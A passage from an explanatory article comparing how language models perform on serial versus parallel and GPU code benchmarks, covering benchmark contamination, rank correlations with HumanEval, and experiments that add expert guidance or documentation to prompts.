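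The serial and parallel prompts also differ slightly in other ways. Serial prompts pass lists as C++ vectors, which store their length, while CUDA and HIP prompts use raw pointers, which do not. On the other hand, the test program launches the kernel with a number of threads stated in the prompt, so the model has one fewer decision to make than a CUDA programmer normally would.

A bigger difficulty is that the forms differ in how common they are as well as how hard they are. Serial C++ is very common in public code, OpenMP is widespread, and Kokkos is a niche library. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute the gap to both scarce training data and the intrinsic difficulty of parallel code. Kokkos helps separate these two causes because its loops look fairly similar to serial ones. If only the distance from serial code mattered, every model should find Kokkos easier than CUDA. The larger models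 in the 2024 study did, but the smaller ones struggled with Kokkos, and the three models that Chaturvedi and colleagues trained did better on CUDA and HIP than on Kokkos. Scarce training data is a likely reason for both results.

In a clearer case, *From Prompts to Performance* (2026) found that models kept using an outdated name for a loop in HPX, a C++ library for parallel programs. They called `hpx::parallel::for_loop` instead of `hpx::experimental::for_loop`. A model that makes this mistake may still get the parallel algorithm right. Minor corrections fixed a substantial share of the failures in that study.

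### Newer models on ParEval's problems

GPT-4 is several generations old, so the next step is to run current models on the same prompts. The University of Maryland's *ParEval Leaderboard* (2024) was meant to track how newer models perform, but it was last updated in March 2024, and GPT-4 is still one of the two best models on it.

*OptiML* (Bhattacharjee, Ping and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved only 10.46% of ParEval in CUDA with one attempt and 32.26% with ten. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 37.8%, which is an average over six parallel forms. The paper also gives no serial score for GPT-5.1 on ParEval, so the gap between serial and parallel code cannot be calculated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an NVIDIA A100, the same type of GPU as in the 2024 study, but their description of the ParEval test does not state the prompt format, the number of attempts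 per problem or whether they used the original test program.

Two older models appear in both sets of results, and their scores show that the scales differ. HPC-Coder-V2-6.7B solved 33.3% of the parallel prompts in its developers' test and 4.74% in this one. StarCoder2-7B solved 15.9% and 2.67%. Testing only CUDA here cannot explain the difference for HPC-Coder-V2, because CUDA and HIP ranked above Kokkos and MPI in its developers' test. Even if the model had done as well on OpenMP as on serial code (67.2%), it would have needed to average at least 26% on CUDA and HIP to reach 33.3% overall.

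The older models' scores are six or seven times too low, so GPT-5.1's is probably too low as well. Multiplying it by the same factor would put it between 60% and 75%, though this is only a rough illustration because pass rates do not scale so neatly. A separate comparison of five CUDA kernels also suggests that the set-up is at fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and three other models all failed to produce code that compiled for three of the kernels, even with up to three automatic repairs. By contrast, code from GPT-5.2, the next version, compiled for 92% of CUDABench's least detailed prompts.

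*ParEVO* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ParEval's problems but asked for code that uses ParlayLib, a C++ library of ready-made parallel operations. In its results, 93% of GPT-5 Thinking's programs compiled but only 5% passed. Only 25% of Gemini 3 Pro's programs compiled, but nearly all of those passed (23% of all its programs). It is hard to believe that GPT-5 knew the library well enough to compile almost every time but got nearly every algorithm wrong. Perhaps its programs were correct but did not use ParlayLib, or returned results in a form that the tests did not accept. Whatever the cause, the 5% pass rate is a poor measure of how well GPT-5 writes parallel code in general.

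### Matched tests from 2026

The newer matched tests do not pair serial C++ with CUDA. *CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the problems fixed and changes the hardware. It uses 106 routines from BLAS, a standard collection of vector and matrix operations, on x86 processors and on Kunpeng, a family of ARM-based chips. It also uses 20 other kernels on both Kunpeng and Sunway, the unusual processor in one of China's supercomputers. All of this is parallel code for processors other than GPUs, with no serial version for comparison. The table gives percentages for a single attempt.

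| Model | BLAS, x86 | BLAS, Kunpeng | 20 kernels, Kunpeng | 20 kernels, Sunway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74 | 76 | 64 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 61 | 49 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48 | 22 | 14 | 22 |

Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32 points lower on Kunpeng than on x86 for the same routines, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% on both and Opus 4.7 did slightly better on Kunpeng. The Opus results contradict their conclusion that all models get substantially worse on Kunpeng, which they blame on a shortage of public example code.

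Sunway code examples are scarce, and Sunway is also hard to program because the programmer has to move data explicitly between a control core and 64 worker cores. With only 20 kernels and five attempts at each, differences of about ten points mean little, but Sonnet 4.6's fall from 49% to 6% is much too large to be chance.

Cheng, Ringoot and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model Cross-Language AI Coding Agent Performance*, tested newer models by giving coding agents serial versions of twelve textbook algorithms in C++, Python and Julia and asking for multi-threaded ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the right results after a single prompt in every language, although GPT-5.4's versions were no faster than the serial code. This is a much easier test than ParEval's prompts that don't include a solution, because the algorithms are well known, the code ran on CPUs, and each agent could take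 many internal steps per prompt.

The closest recent equivalent to ParEval's serial-parallel comparison is by Bantel, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?*. Their agents wrote seven numerical kernels in serial C++ and in four frameworks for task-based parallelism, in which the programmer splits the work into tasks and specifies which tasks must wait for which. The agents could compile and test their code. For the parallel versions they also received a correct serial kernel, so they did not have to work out the algorithm. The models were open-weight ones that can run on a single machine, well below the strongest of late 2026, and two of the five almost never produced working code. These are the results for the other three:

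| Kernel | Serial, correct out of 3 | Parallel, correct out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximating π | 3 | 11 |
| Scaling and adding vectors | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix times vector | 3 | 11 |
| Matrix times matrix | 2 | 11 |
| Cholesky factorisation | 3 | 4 |
| LU factorisation | 3 | 6 |
| Solving linear equations | 3 | 6 |

Overall, 95% of the serial kernels and 73% of the parallel ones were correct, a gap of 22 points. Almost all of the gap comes from the last three kernels. The models did as well in parallel as in serial on the first four, which consist of pieces that threads can compute separately. A factorisation splits a matrix into simpler matrices, and each stage needs results from the stage before, so the tasks have to run in the right order.

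At least for the three capable models, success in the tests by Bantel and colleagues varied more with the kernel than with the framework. Results ranged from 17 correct kernels out of 21 for OpenMP tasks and HPX to 11 for TTG, the newest framework, but from 12 correct out of 12 to 4 out of 12 across kernels. They nevertheless conclude that success depends more on how familiar a framework is than on how difficult the parallel algorithm is.

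The rule that code must follow the requested form also affects the parallel score. Seven of the 23 parallel failures were kernels by one model, Qwen3.6-35B, that gave correct results but contained no parallelism. Counting them as correct would raise the parallel score from 73% to 81%. Bantel and colleagues were right not to count them, but these failures show that a model can fail a parallel test by writing correct serial code.

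Parallel code also creates more places for ordinary mistakes. One kernel for approximating π had to split 4,294,967,296 steps among the threads. It stored that number as a 32-bit integer, which turned it into 0, and a later line then reduced the work to a single task that covered only the first thread's share. The answer was right with one thread and wrong with any other number. Bantel and colleagues caught the error because they ran every kernel with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 threads and required a correct result each time. A serial version doesn't divide the steps among threads, so it doesn't need the code that failed here.

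## Does a higher general score predict a higher GPU score?

Models do worse on parallel code than on serial code, but a general benchmark could still help someone choose a model for GPU work if the models that are best at general coding are also best at GPU code. That seems to be true when the general scores are far apart, but the leading models' HumanEval scores are now close together.

### HumanEval's ceiling

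In 2021, Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a set of test results that the company updated until July 2025, covers the last part of the rise in scores, from late 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo was already above 80%.

| Model | Released | HumanEval, one attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 91.0 |
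| o1-preview | September 2024 | 92.4 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | January 2025 | 97.6 |
| o4-mini (high reasoning effort) | April 2025 | 99.3 |

By March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the top score, 97.6%, in a list of 75 models on Price Per Token, a price comparison website. At least nine entries tied at 97.0%, one problem behind. The most expensive of the nine cost about seven times as much per input token as the cheapest.

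HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 90% is only 16 problems short of perfect. If a model would solve 92% of all problems like these, its score on 164 of them has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 164), or about 2.1 points, so it could easily score anywhere from 88% to 96%. Comparing two models on the same problems is a little more precise. Suppose model A solves 151 problems and model B solves 155, with six that only B solves and two that only A solves. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among those eight problems would still occur about 29% of the time.

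At this level, scores can also depend on things other than coding ability. In OpenAI's table, o3 scored 87.4% on HumanEval, and GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model, scored 87.0%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3 scored 82.8% and GPT-4.1 nano scored 50.3%. OpenAI does not explain o3's low HumanEval score.

### Weak tests and leaked problems

Some programs that pass HumanEval are wrong. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764 and named the new version HumanEval+. They asked ChatGPT for tricky inputs, automatically altered those to make many more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. The largest drop in score among the 26 models was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts counted.

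One HumanEval problem asks for the distinct elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted the shared elements and then turned them into a Python set, which does not keep their order. The function still passed HumanEval's tests because small whole numbers often happen to come out of a set in order. It fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1], because Python's standard interpreter puts the 8 first. GPU benchmarks also have tests that miss wrong code, as in the running-minimum example, so better tests would lower scores on both general and GPU benchmarks.

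The extra tests also changed the ranking. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, beat ChatGPT on HumanEval+ but not on HumanEval. Liu and colleagues also found vague descriptions and some wrong reference solutions in HumanEval, so the last few points on it may partly come from guessing what the tests expect.

Models may also have seen the problems in training. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) searched two public training datasets for HumanEval's solutions. It found 12.2% of the problems in one and 18.9% in the other, according to *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024). Models did much better on problems whose solutions resembled something in their training data, and problem difficulty and length did not explain the difference.

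Some recent models were trained on nearly the whole test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a test problem, then let them keep generating text after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next four HumanEval problems in order, including their reference solutions and the original misspelling "examble". The study counted a problem as leaked only if the model reproduced both the description and the reference solution exactly.

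| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked (%) |
|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 |

ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval, but only 3.7%, or six problems, if every leaked problem counts as wrong. MiMo drops from 98.8% to 25.8%. These adjusted scores are lower limits, since a model could have solved many of the problems without having seen them. ERNIE's lower leak rate on HumanEval+, 6.1%, is probably not evidence that it hadn't seen those problems. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems, and if its reference solutions are worded differently, reproducing the original ones would not count as a match.

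Both faults make the gap between HumanEval and GPU scores look larger than the gap in ability. We can't tell from this study how much larger it looks for the models that lead the GPU benchmarks, because the study tested none from OpenAI or Anthropic. GPU benchmarks that draw on public code may have leaked too. Leaks matter more for rankings, because they can lift one model above another without making it better at programming. On average over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE ranked first of the four models before the adjustment and last after it.

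Newer general benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports results on 89 software engineering tasks before and after small changes to them. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%, so Kimi still ranked higher despite the large drops.

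### Rankings on parallel and GPU code

The seven models that Nichols and colleagues tested on ParEval were released before HumanEval scores became tightly clustered, so they allow a fairer comparison of rankings. All figures are percentages for one attempt.

| Model | HumanEval | ParEval, parallel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.1 | 37.8 |
| Phind-CodeLlama-V2 | 72.0 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.5 | 39.6 |
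| CodeLlama-34B | 45.1 | between 10.2 and 18.6 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 35.1 | between 10.2 and 18.6 |
| StarCoderBase | 30.4 | between 10.2 and 18.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 30.0 | between 10.2 and 18.6 |

The three best models on HumanEval are also the three best on parallel code, by a wide margin. The rank correlation across all seven models is between 0.54 and 0.89, depending on the order of the bottom four. HumanEval separates strong models from weak ones here but gives the wrong order among the top three, where the rank correlation is -0.5.

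GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 22.6 points on HumanEval but trailed it by 1.8 on ParEval's parallel prompts. The 1.8-point gap could easily be chance. Each score comes from 360 prompts, so its standard error is about 2.6 points, and more in practice because the prompts are six versions of the same 60 problems. The loss of GPT-4's HumanEval lead is harder to explain. Parallelism does not seem to be the reason, because the two models also tied on ParEval's serial prompts.

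Nichols and colleagues point out that GPT-4 often gave the same answer in most or all of its 20 attempts. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in 30% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 50%. If it instead always gave its most common answer, its score on that prompt would drop from 30% to zero. On a prompt it gets right 60% of the time, the same change would raise its score to 100%. This could have lowered GPT-4's score on the parallel prompts, most of which it failed, but it should have raised its score on the serial ones.

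The HumanEval lead, which comes from other projects' tests, may itself be too large. GPT-4's 84.1% is close to the 83.7% that OpenAI measured for the same version, but GPT-3.5's 61.5% is more doubtful. That score puts GPT-3.5 ten points behind Phind-CodeLlama-V2, while Liu and colleagues found a Phind-CodeLlama model no better than ChatGPT on the original HumanEval.

Newer models can be compared only roughly on CUDA code, because their HumanEval scores come from three different testers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.4% on HumanEval in Price Per Token's list, and GPT-5 scored 95.7% in the tests by Jin and colleagues, a difference of about three problems. On the second release of NVIDIA's ComputeEval, GPT-5 solved 58% and R1 solved 44%. Llama 3.1 405B, with 89.0% on HumanEval in OpenAI's table, solved 34%. The pattern matches ParEval's. Llama, clearly the weakest of the three on HumanEval, also came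 last on ComputeEval, while GPT-5 and R1 swapped places.

### DomainCodeBench

In *Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether general coding performance carries over to specialised programming. Their benchmark, DomainCodeBench, has 2,400 tasks in 15 programming languages, with 200 tasks for each of 12 domains, such as blockchain, robotics, games, web development and deep learning. They took functions from popular GitHub projects and had programmers rewrite their descriptions by hand, so that models could not simply match them to training data.

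These domains are application areas. One deep learning task, for example, is to write a method that computes a model's training loss by calling PyTorch and other functions in the same project. The programmer doesn't write or edit the underlying GPU kernels, so the results are evidence about specialised programming but only indirect evidence about handling threads and memory.

Zheng and colleagues scored the models' code with CodeBLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a program's text and structure match the reference solution. They did not run the code because that would have meant setting up hundreds of projects. The table shows each of the ten models' HumanEval score and the average of its 12 domain scores.

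| Model | HumanEval, one attempt (%) | Average CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.5 | 40.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 52.4 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 50.6 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 45.1 | 40.0 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 45.1 | 37.9 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 42.7 | 40.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.6 | 37.9 |
| StarCoder | 34.8 | 35.5 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 31.1 | 34.1 |

GPT-4 led HumanEval by 31 points but came first in only two of the twelve domains, games and mobile apps. DeepSeekCoder-33B, third on HumanEval, came first in the other ten. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B and StarCoder2-15B had equal HumanEval scores, but DeepSeekCoder-6.7B was 7 points ahead on blockchain code and 2 points behind on both deep learning and games.

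Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that general and domain performance are decoupled is too strong. The rank correlation between the two columns above is 0.88. It is positive in all twelve individual domains, ranging from 0.39 for games to 0.91 for data analysis. The best general model was often not the best in a domain, but a model's general rank was a good guide to its domain rank. GPT-4 may also have lost its lead because CodeBLEU gives a correct program a lower score when its style differs from the reference.

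Five experienced programmers also looked for the causes of errors in the models' answers, and could assign several causes to one answer. They attributed 97% to not knowing the surrounding project, 77% to trouble with specialised libraries, 66% to unfamiliar algorithms or workflows in the domain, and 50% to misunderstanding the task. In one example, GPT-4 had to query a project's database and used `self.accounts`, which did not exist, instead of the project's `self.read_group`. It could not have worked out that name from domain knowledge. As with CUDABench's shortest prompts, many failures came from information missing from the prompt.

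Extra context raised scores by about 38%, or roughly 15 points on an average of 38. The paper attributes this to domain-specific knowledge, but the 38% figure matches a test in which nine open models saw similar code from the same project and the project functions that the reference solution calls. Details of the outside libraries the solution needs are closer to domain knowledge, and adding only those raised scores by about 9%. Part of the larger gain may also come from the scoring, because a model that copies the style of neighbouring code will look more like the reference solution whether or not its program works.

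### One common ability?

Studies of many benchmarks mostly find that models that do well on one do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or maths, and 0.68 for those in different categories. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single factor of general ability behind the benchmarks on a leaderboard.

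In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Yiven Zhu (2026) looked for the weighted average of scores on 12 benchmarks that best captures the differences between models. For the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12, this single average captured 79.4% of the differences. On this evidence, a good general score should predict a good GPU score.

Much of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, though. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the common factor. One test that Epoch AI gives as an example has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Buyers usually choose between models released within a few months of each other, and the correlation among those is likely to be lower.

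Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by period and compared their scores on four benchmarks, including HumanEval. The leading component explained 92% of the differences among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models, and HumanEval's ceiling may explain part of the drop, because chance affects the ranking more when scores are close together.

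*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents, gives the weakest support for a single ability. One component explained only 25.0% to 33.5% of the variation in model rankings across individual benchmarks. The true share is probably higher, because many results were missing and the researchers filled them in with the average, which tends to weaken correlations.

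Coding may not be a single skill. *DevBench* (2026) tested nine models on six kinds of coding task in six programming languages. The rank correlation between kinds of task was 0.74 for the most similar pair, but only 0.16 between using library functions and understanding what code is for.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for a common factor in benchmark scores. A single underlying ability may drive all the scores, so anything that improves it improves GPU code too. Or the skills may be separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the second explanation because it also found a smaller pattern in which Claude models do well at agent tasks and less well at maths and vision. If the second explanation is right, a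 model's GPU skill depends on whether its developer worked on it, and a general score is weak evidence of that.

Epoch AI suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that has not leaked follow the common factor. A GPU benchmark would be a good candidate, but none of these studies reports results for one. CUDABench and the two-release ComputeEval comparison each cover seven models. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, compared with about 0.45 for twenty models.

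## Does giving the model the missing knowledge close the gap?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop on CUDABench's shortest prompts to missing knowledge. On this account, a model that writes good Python already has the programming skill that a GPU kernel needs but lacks certain facts. This is easy to test by adding those facts to the prompt. Success should rise, and if nothing else was missing, the gap should close.

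The facts come in three kinds, and how a model fails should depend on which kind it lacks.

| Missing fact | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | How to find a running minimum in rounds of comparisons | The code compiles but gives wrong answers, or does far too much work |
| Interface | The name and arguments of a library function | The code does not compile |
| Hardware | A GPU fetches global memory 32 bytes at a time | The answer is right but the kernel is slow |

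Interfaces look like the smallest of these problems for CUDA, since code from most models tested on CUDABench compiled more than 90% of the time.

A prompt can also help by specifying the task, for example by giving the scaling factor in the Haar task, rather than by supplying missing knowledge. A fair experiment has to specify the task fully in both conditions and vary only the know-how provided.

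### Expert guidance on 26 GPU tasks

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *D2K-BENCH*, using 26 tasks from software for training and running large language models. One example is the attention step, in which a model computes how much each earlier word matters for predicting the next. For each task, a coding agent received a description, a slow but correct PyTorch version, the input sizes, the tolerances and an empty function to fill in. The agent wrote the kernel in Triton, a Python-like language that hides some of the thread and memory management, and had up to 350 turns to compile, test, time and revise its code on an NVIDIA B200 GPU.

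Each model did every task with and without a written guide to an expert's design. The guide covers the algorithm, data movement and storage, and low-level execution tricks. It explains why each idea works but leaves out tuning values, and the agents never saw the expert's code.

The performance score measures a kernel's speed relative to the first correct kernel that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote without guidance, so a score of 2 means twice as fast. A failed task counts as 0.5. Li and colleagues average the task scores with a geometric mean, which gives a doubling and a halving of speed equal weight.

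| Model | Correct, no guidance | Correct, guidance | Score, no guidance | Score, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 26 | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 26 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 26 | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 25 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 25 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| All five | 121 of 130 | 128 of 130 | 1.46 | 1.95 |

With the guidance, correctness rose from 93.1% to 98.5%, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 account for all of the rise. The other three models solved every task with or without it, so they had no correctness gap to close, at least on tasks with a reference program and a chance to test. The guidance also made their code faster, raising their mean speedup from 1.69 to 2.49.

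The expert kernels score 2.33. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most from the guidance, 67%, and matched the expert kernels. GPT-6 Astra beat them without guidance and gained another 24% with it. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because each expert implementation had to handle every input size of a task, while at least one task lets agents use a separate kernel for each size.

The two weaker models mostly gained by failing less often. If you take out the failed tasks, GLM-5.3's kernels averaged about 1.45 without guidance and 1.39 with it, and Kimi K3's went from about 1.35 to 1.44. (The averages cover slightly different tasks, and the newly solved ones may be harder.)

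The effect may well be smaller on other tasks. Li and colleagues picked tasks for which an expert had already found a design that saves computation or memory traffic, so a guide to that design was bound to contain something useful. Many everyday kernels have no such design. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra effort, though. Claude Opus 4.8's guided runs cost about 30% more ($820 against $632), but nearly all of the increase was for rereading text already in its context, and the model wrote only 2.4% more.

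### What the guidance contains: the Muon task

One task comes from Muon, an optimiser that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. Muon takes a matrix of proposed weight changes and makes its rows roughly perpendicular and equal in length. The kernel does this in five rounds. One of its three input sizes is a batch of 32 matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns.

Call one of these matrices X. Each round computes

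$$R = XX^\top, \qquad P = aI + bR + cR^2, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = PX$$

where a, b and c are given numbers that differ from round to round, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. R and P are square, with 4,096 rows and columns. X is about 2.7 times as wide as that, so the products that involve X are the expensive ones. The obvious program does two of them in every round, one for R and one for PX.

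The guide's main idea is to stop updating X. A round needs the latest R, and there is a way to get it from the old R:

$$R_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{new}}X_{\text{new}}^\top = PXX^\top P^\top = PRP^\top$$

The program can therefore leave X unchanged, update R in each round and multiply the five P matrices together into a single square matrix Q. At the end it multiplies X by Q once. The answer is the same apart from rounding.

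Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one kernel for this task with the guide and one without it, and Li and colleagues print the main loop of each, so we can count the work. We count multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices as 1 unit of work. Many of the products are symmetric, meaning they mirror themselves across the diagonal, so both kernels halve the work for those products by computing one half and copying it to the other.

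| Operation | Cost of each | Times used, no guidance | Times used, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing R from X | 1.34 | 5 | 1 |
| Square matrix times square matrix | 0.5 | 5 | 17 |
| Square matrix times X | 2.69 | 5 | 1 |
| Total cost | | 22.7 | 12.5 |

By this count, the unguided kernel does 1.8 times as much arithmetic as the guided one. Their measured scores were 7.22 and 11.95, so the guided kernel is 1.66 times as fast. The algebra therefore accounts for roughly the whole gain.

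Claude Opus 4.8 didn't follow the guide completely. To stop rounding errors from building up, the expert's version applies Q to X after two rounds, rebuilds R from the result and starts again. The agent skipped this restart, and its kernel passed the tests at all three input sizes. With the restart, the total in the table would be about 15 instead of 12.5, so skipping it probably made the kernel faster. It is unclear whether this is safe on less convenient inputs than those in the tests.

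Claude Opus 4.8 does not seem to have come up with the idea of Q on its own. In a separate run, Li and colleagues gave it no guide and asked only for a written design. It proposed computing just half of each symmetric product, but its design still updated X in every round.

### Which parts of the guidance helped

Li and colleagues also tested the three strongest models with no guide, then with the algorithm, then with the data movement added, and finally with the full guide, including low-level tricks. Speed went up at each stage for all three. On average, the algorithm added the most, and for GPT-6 Astra it accounted for most of the total gain. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the low-level tricks added more than the data movement did. The models seem to have lacked knowledge of both algorithms and hardware. The stages always came in the same order, though, so we don't know what the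 low-level tricks would do for an agent that had to find the algorithm itself.

Li and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, score each kernel from 0 to 100 on how much of the expert's design ended up in the code, without seeing the kernel's speed. The average rose from 57 to 70. Failed kernels got zero, which exaggerates the rise a little. Among correct kernels, the average rose from about 62 to 71.

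On this scale, 75 means that a kernel has all the main elements and lacks only refinements. The typical guided kernel scores lower, so it leaves out something the agent had been given in writing. Missing knowledge can't explain those omissions. Some may be harmless or even sensible, like the skipped restart, and the scores only loosely track speed. GPT-6 Astra's unguided kernels scored 68 but were faster than Claude Opus 4.8's guided ones, which scored 70.

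An earlier study from Baidu, *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. The team entered a contest to speed up five operations used in language models. In one version, engineers wrote guides, collected reference code and steered the agents when they got stuck. In the other, an automated search worked without that help. Its kernels were between 1.35 and 13.25 times slower than those from the first version, and two of the five were slower than the contest's baseline code. But the engineers also chose when to switch models and which programming language to try, so their written knowledge can explain only part of the difference.

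### Chips with less public code

If models fail because they lack facts, they should fail most where the facts are rarest. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MultiKernelBench*, set 285 machine-learning operations for three makes of chip: NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's NPUs. A PyTorch program defines each operation, so the task is the same for all three and only the kernel language changes. There is a great deal of public CUDA code, and much less in Google's Pallas or Huawei's AscendC. Every prompt included one worked example, a kernel that adds two arrays. These are the percentages solved in one attempt by four of the seven models, which date from November 2024 to May 2025:

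| Model | NVIDIA (CUDA) | Google (Pallas) | Huawei (AscendC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.0 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning mode) | 44.2 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 6.3 | 1.8 |

The errors seem to come from missing facts about the interface of Huawei's AscendC library, rather than from misunderstanding the operations being programmed. Claude Sonnet 4's code compiled for 92.3% of the tasks in CUDA but 5.3% in AscendC. About three quarters of all AscendC compile failures contained the phrase "no member named", which the compiler prints when a program calls something that doesn't exist. For example, when asked for a softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities), models called `AscendC::Softmax`, which Wen and colleagues report does not exist.

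AscendC is also harder to write than CUDA. Even adding two arrays takes explicit steps to copy data in, compute and copy the result out. Pallas is a better test because the same kernel takes only a few lines of Python, fewer than in CUDA. Models still solved less than 10% of the Pallas tasks, and difficulty is unlikely to explain that.

Wen and colleagues then replaced the addition example with one from the same category as the task, mostly from official documentation and open-source code. A matrix multiplication task now came with a matrix multiplication kernel. They did this for five categories that together have 52 tasks, and they report the three best models on each chip. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

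| Chip and model | Addition example | Same-category example |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Qwen3-235B (reasoning mode) | 11 | 27 |
| Google, DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 23 |
| Google, Qwen3-235B | 9 | 21 |
| Huawei, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Huawei, GPT-4o | 5 | 13 |
| Huawei, DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 10 |

One relevant example at least doubled the score in every row. With only the addition example, Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode solved 39 of the same 52 tasks on NVIDIA's chips, so the relevant example closed more than half of its gap between Google's chips and NVIDIA's (from 28 tasks to 12). Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 on NVIDIA's chips, and the relevant example closed less than a quarter of its gap between Huawei's chips and NVIDIA's. These gains look somewhat larger than they would for all seven models because only the best three are reported.

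An example also gives a model code to adapt, which it can do without understanding the code. No model solved any Huawei normalisation or reduction task, even with the matching example. Many of the reduction kernels failed on three-dimensional inputs, and the example given to the models was two-dimensional.

Missing facts convincingly explain the weak results in Pallas and AscendC, but they may not explain those in CUDA, where the models' code usually compiled. Over half of the failures among compiled CUDA kernels were wrong output values, which a list of function names would not fix.

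### Documentation in the prompt

A direct test for CUDA would add the relevant pages of NVIDIA's manual to CUDABench's prompts and rerun the benchmark, but the closest evidence comes from other kinds of work. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests coding agents on a range of professional tasks with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions, reference material and scripts. Human-written skills raised the pass rate by 18 to 25 percentage points on three combinations of agent and model.

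Longer guidance does not always help more. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, breaks down an earlier set of SkillsBench results by the kind of guidance. Focused guidance of moderate length raised pass rates by 18.8 points, while exhaustive documentation lowered them by 2.9. The survey treats this pattern as a hypothesis, and length may not be the cause, because different tasks came with different kinds of guidance. If it holds, giving a model a whole CUDA manual could lower its pass rate. DomainCodeBench found a smaller gain, about 9%, from adding details of outside libraries, which is another reason to expect modest improvement.

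Some of the benefit of skills comes from the same problem as in the Haar case. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, read SkillsBench's source code and reanalysed 8,769 of its runs. They found two cases where success depended on quirks of the grading code and one where the task left a definition open. These three accounted for 17% of the total gain from skills. Without them, the average gain fell from 17.6 points to 15.3, so most of it was real. Li and colleagues' GPU tasks are less exposed to this problem because the agents had the reference program and the tolerances in both conditions.

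*daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to GPU documentation. It keeps a library of short notes on optimisation techniques and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. Removing the notes sharply reduced performance, especially on hard tasks. But the model had been trained to work with such notes, so part of the drop may come from its dependence on them.

### Did the model lack the fact or fail to use it?

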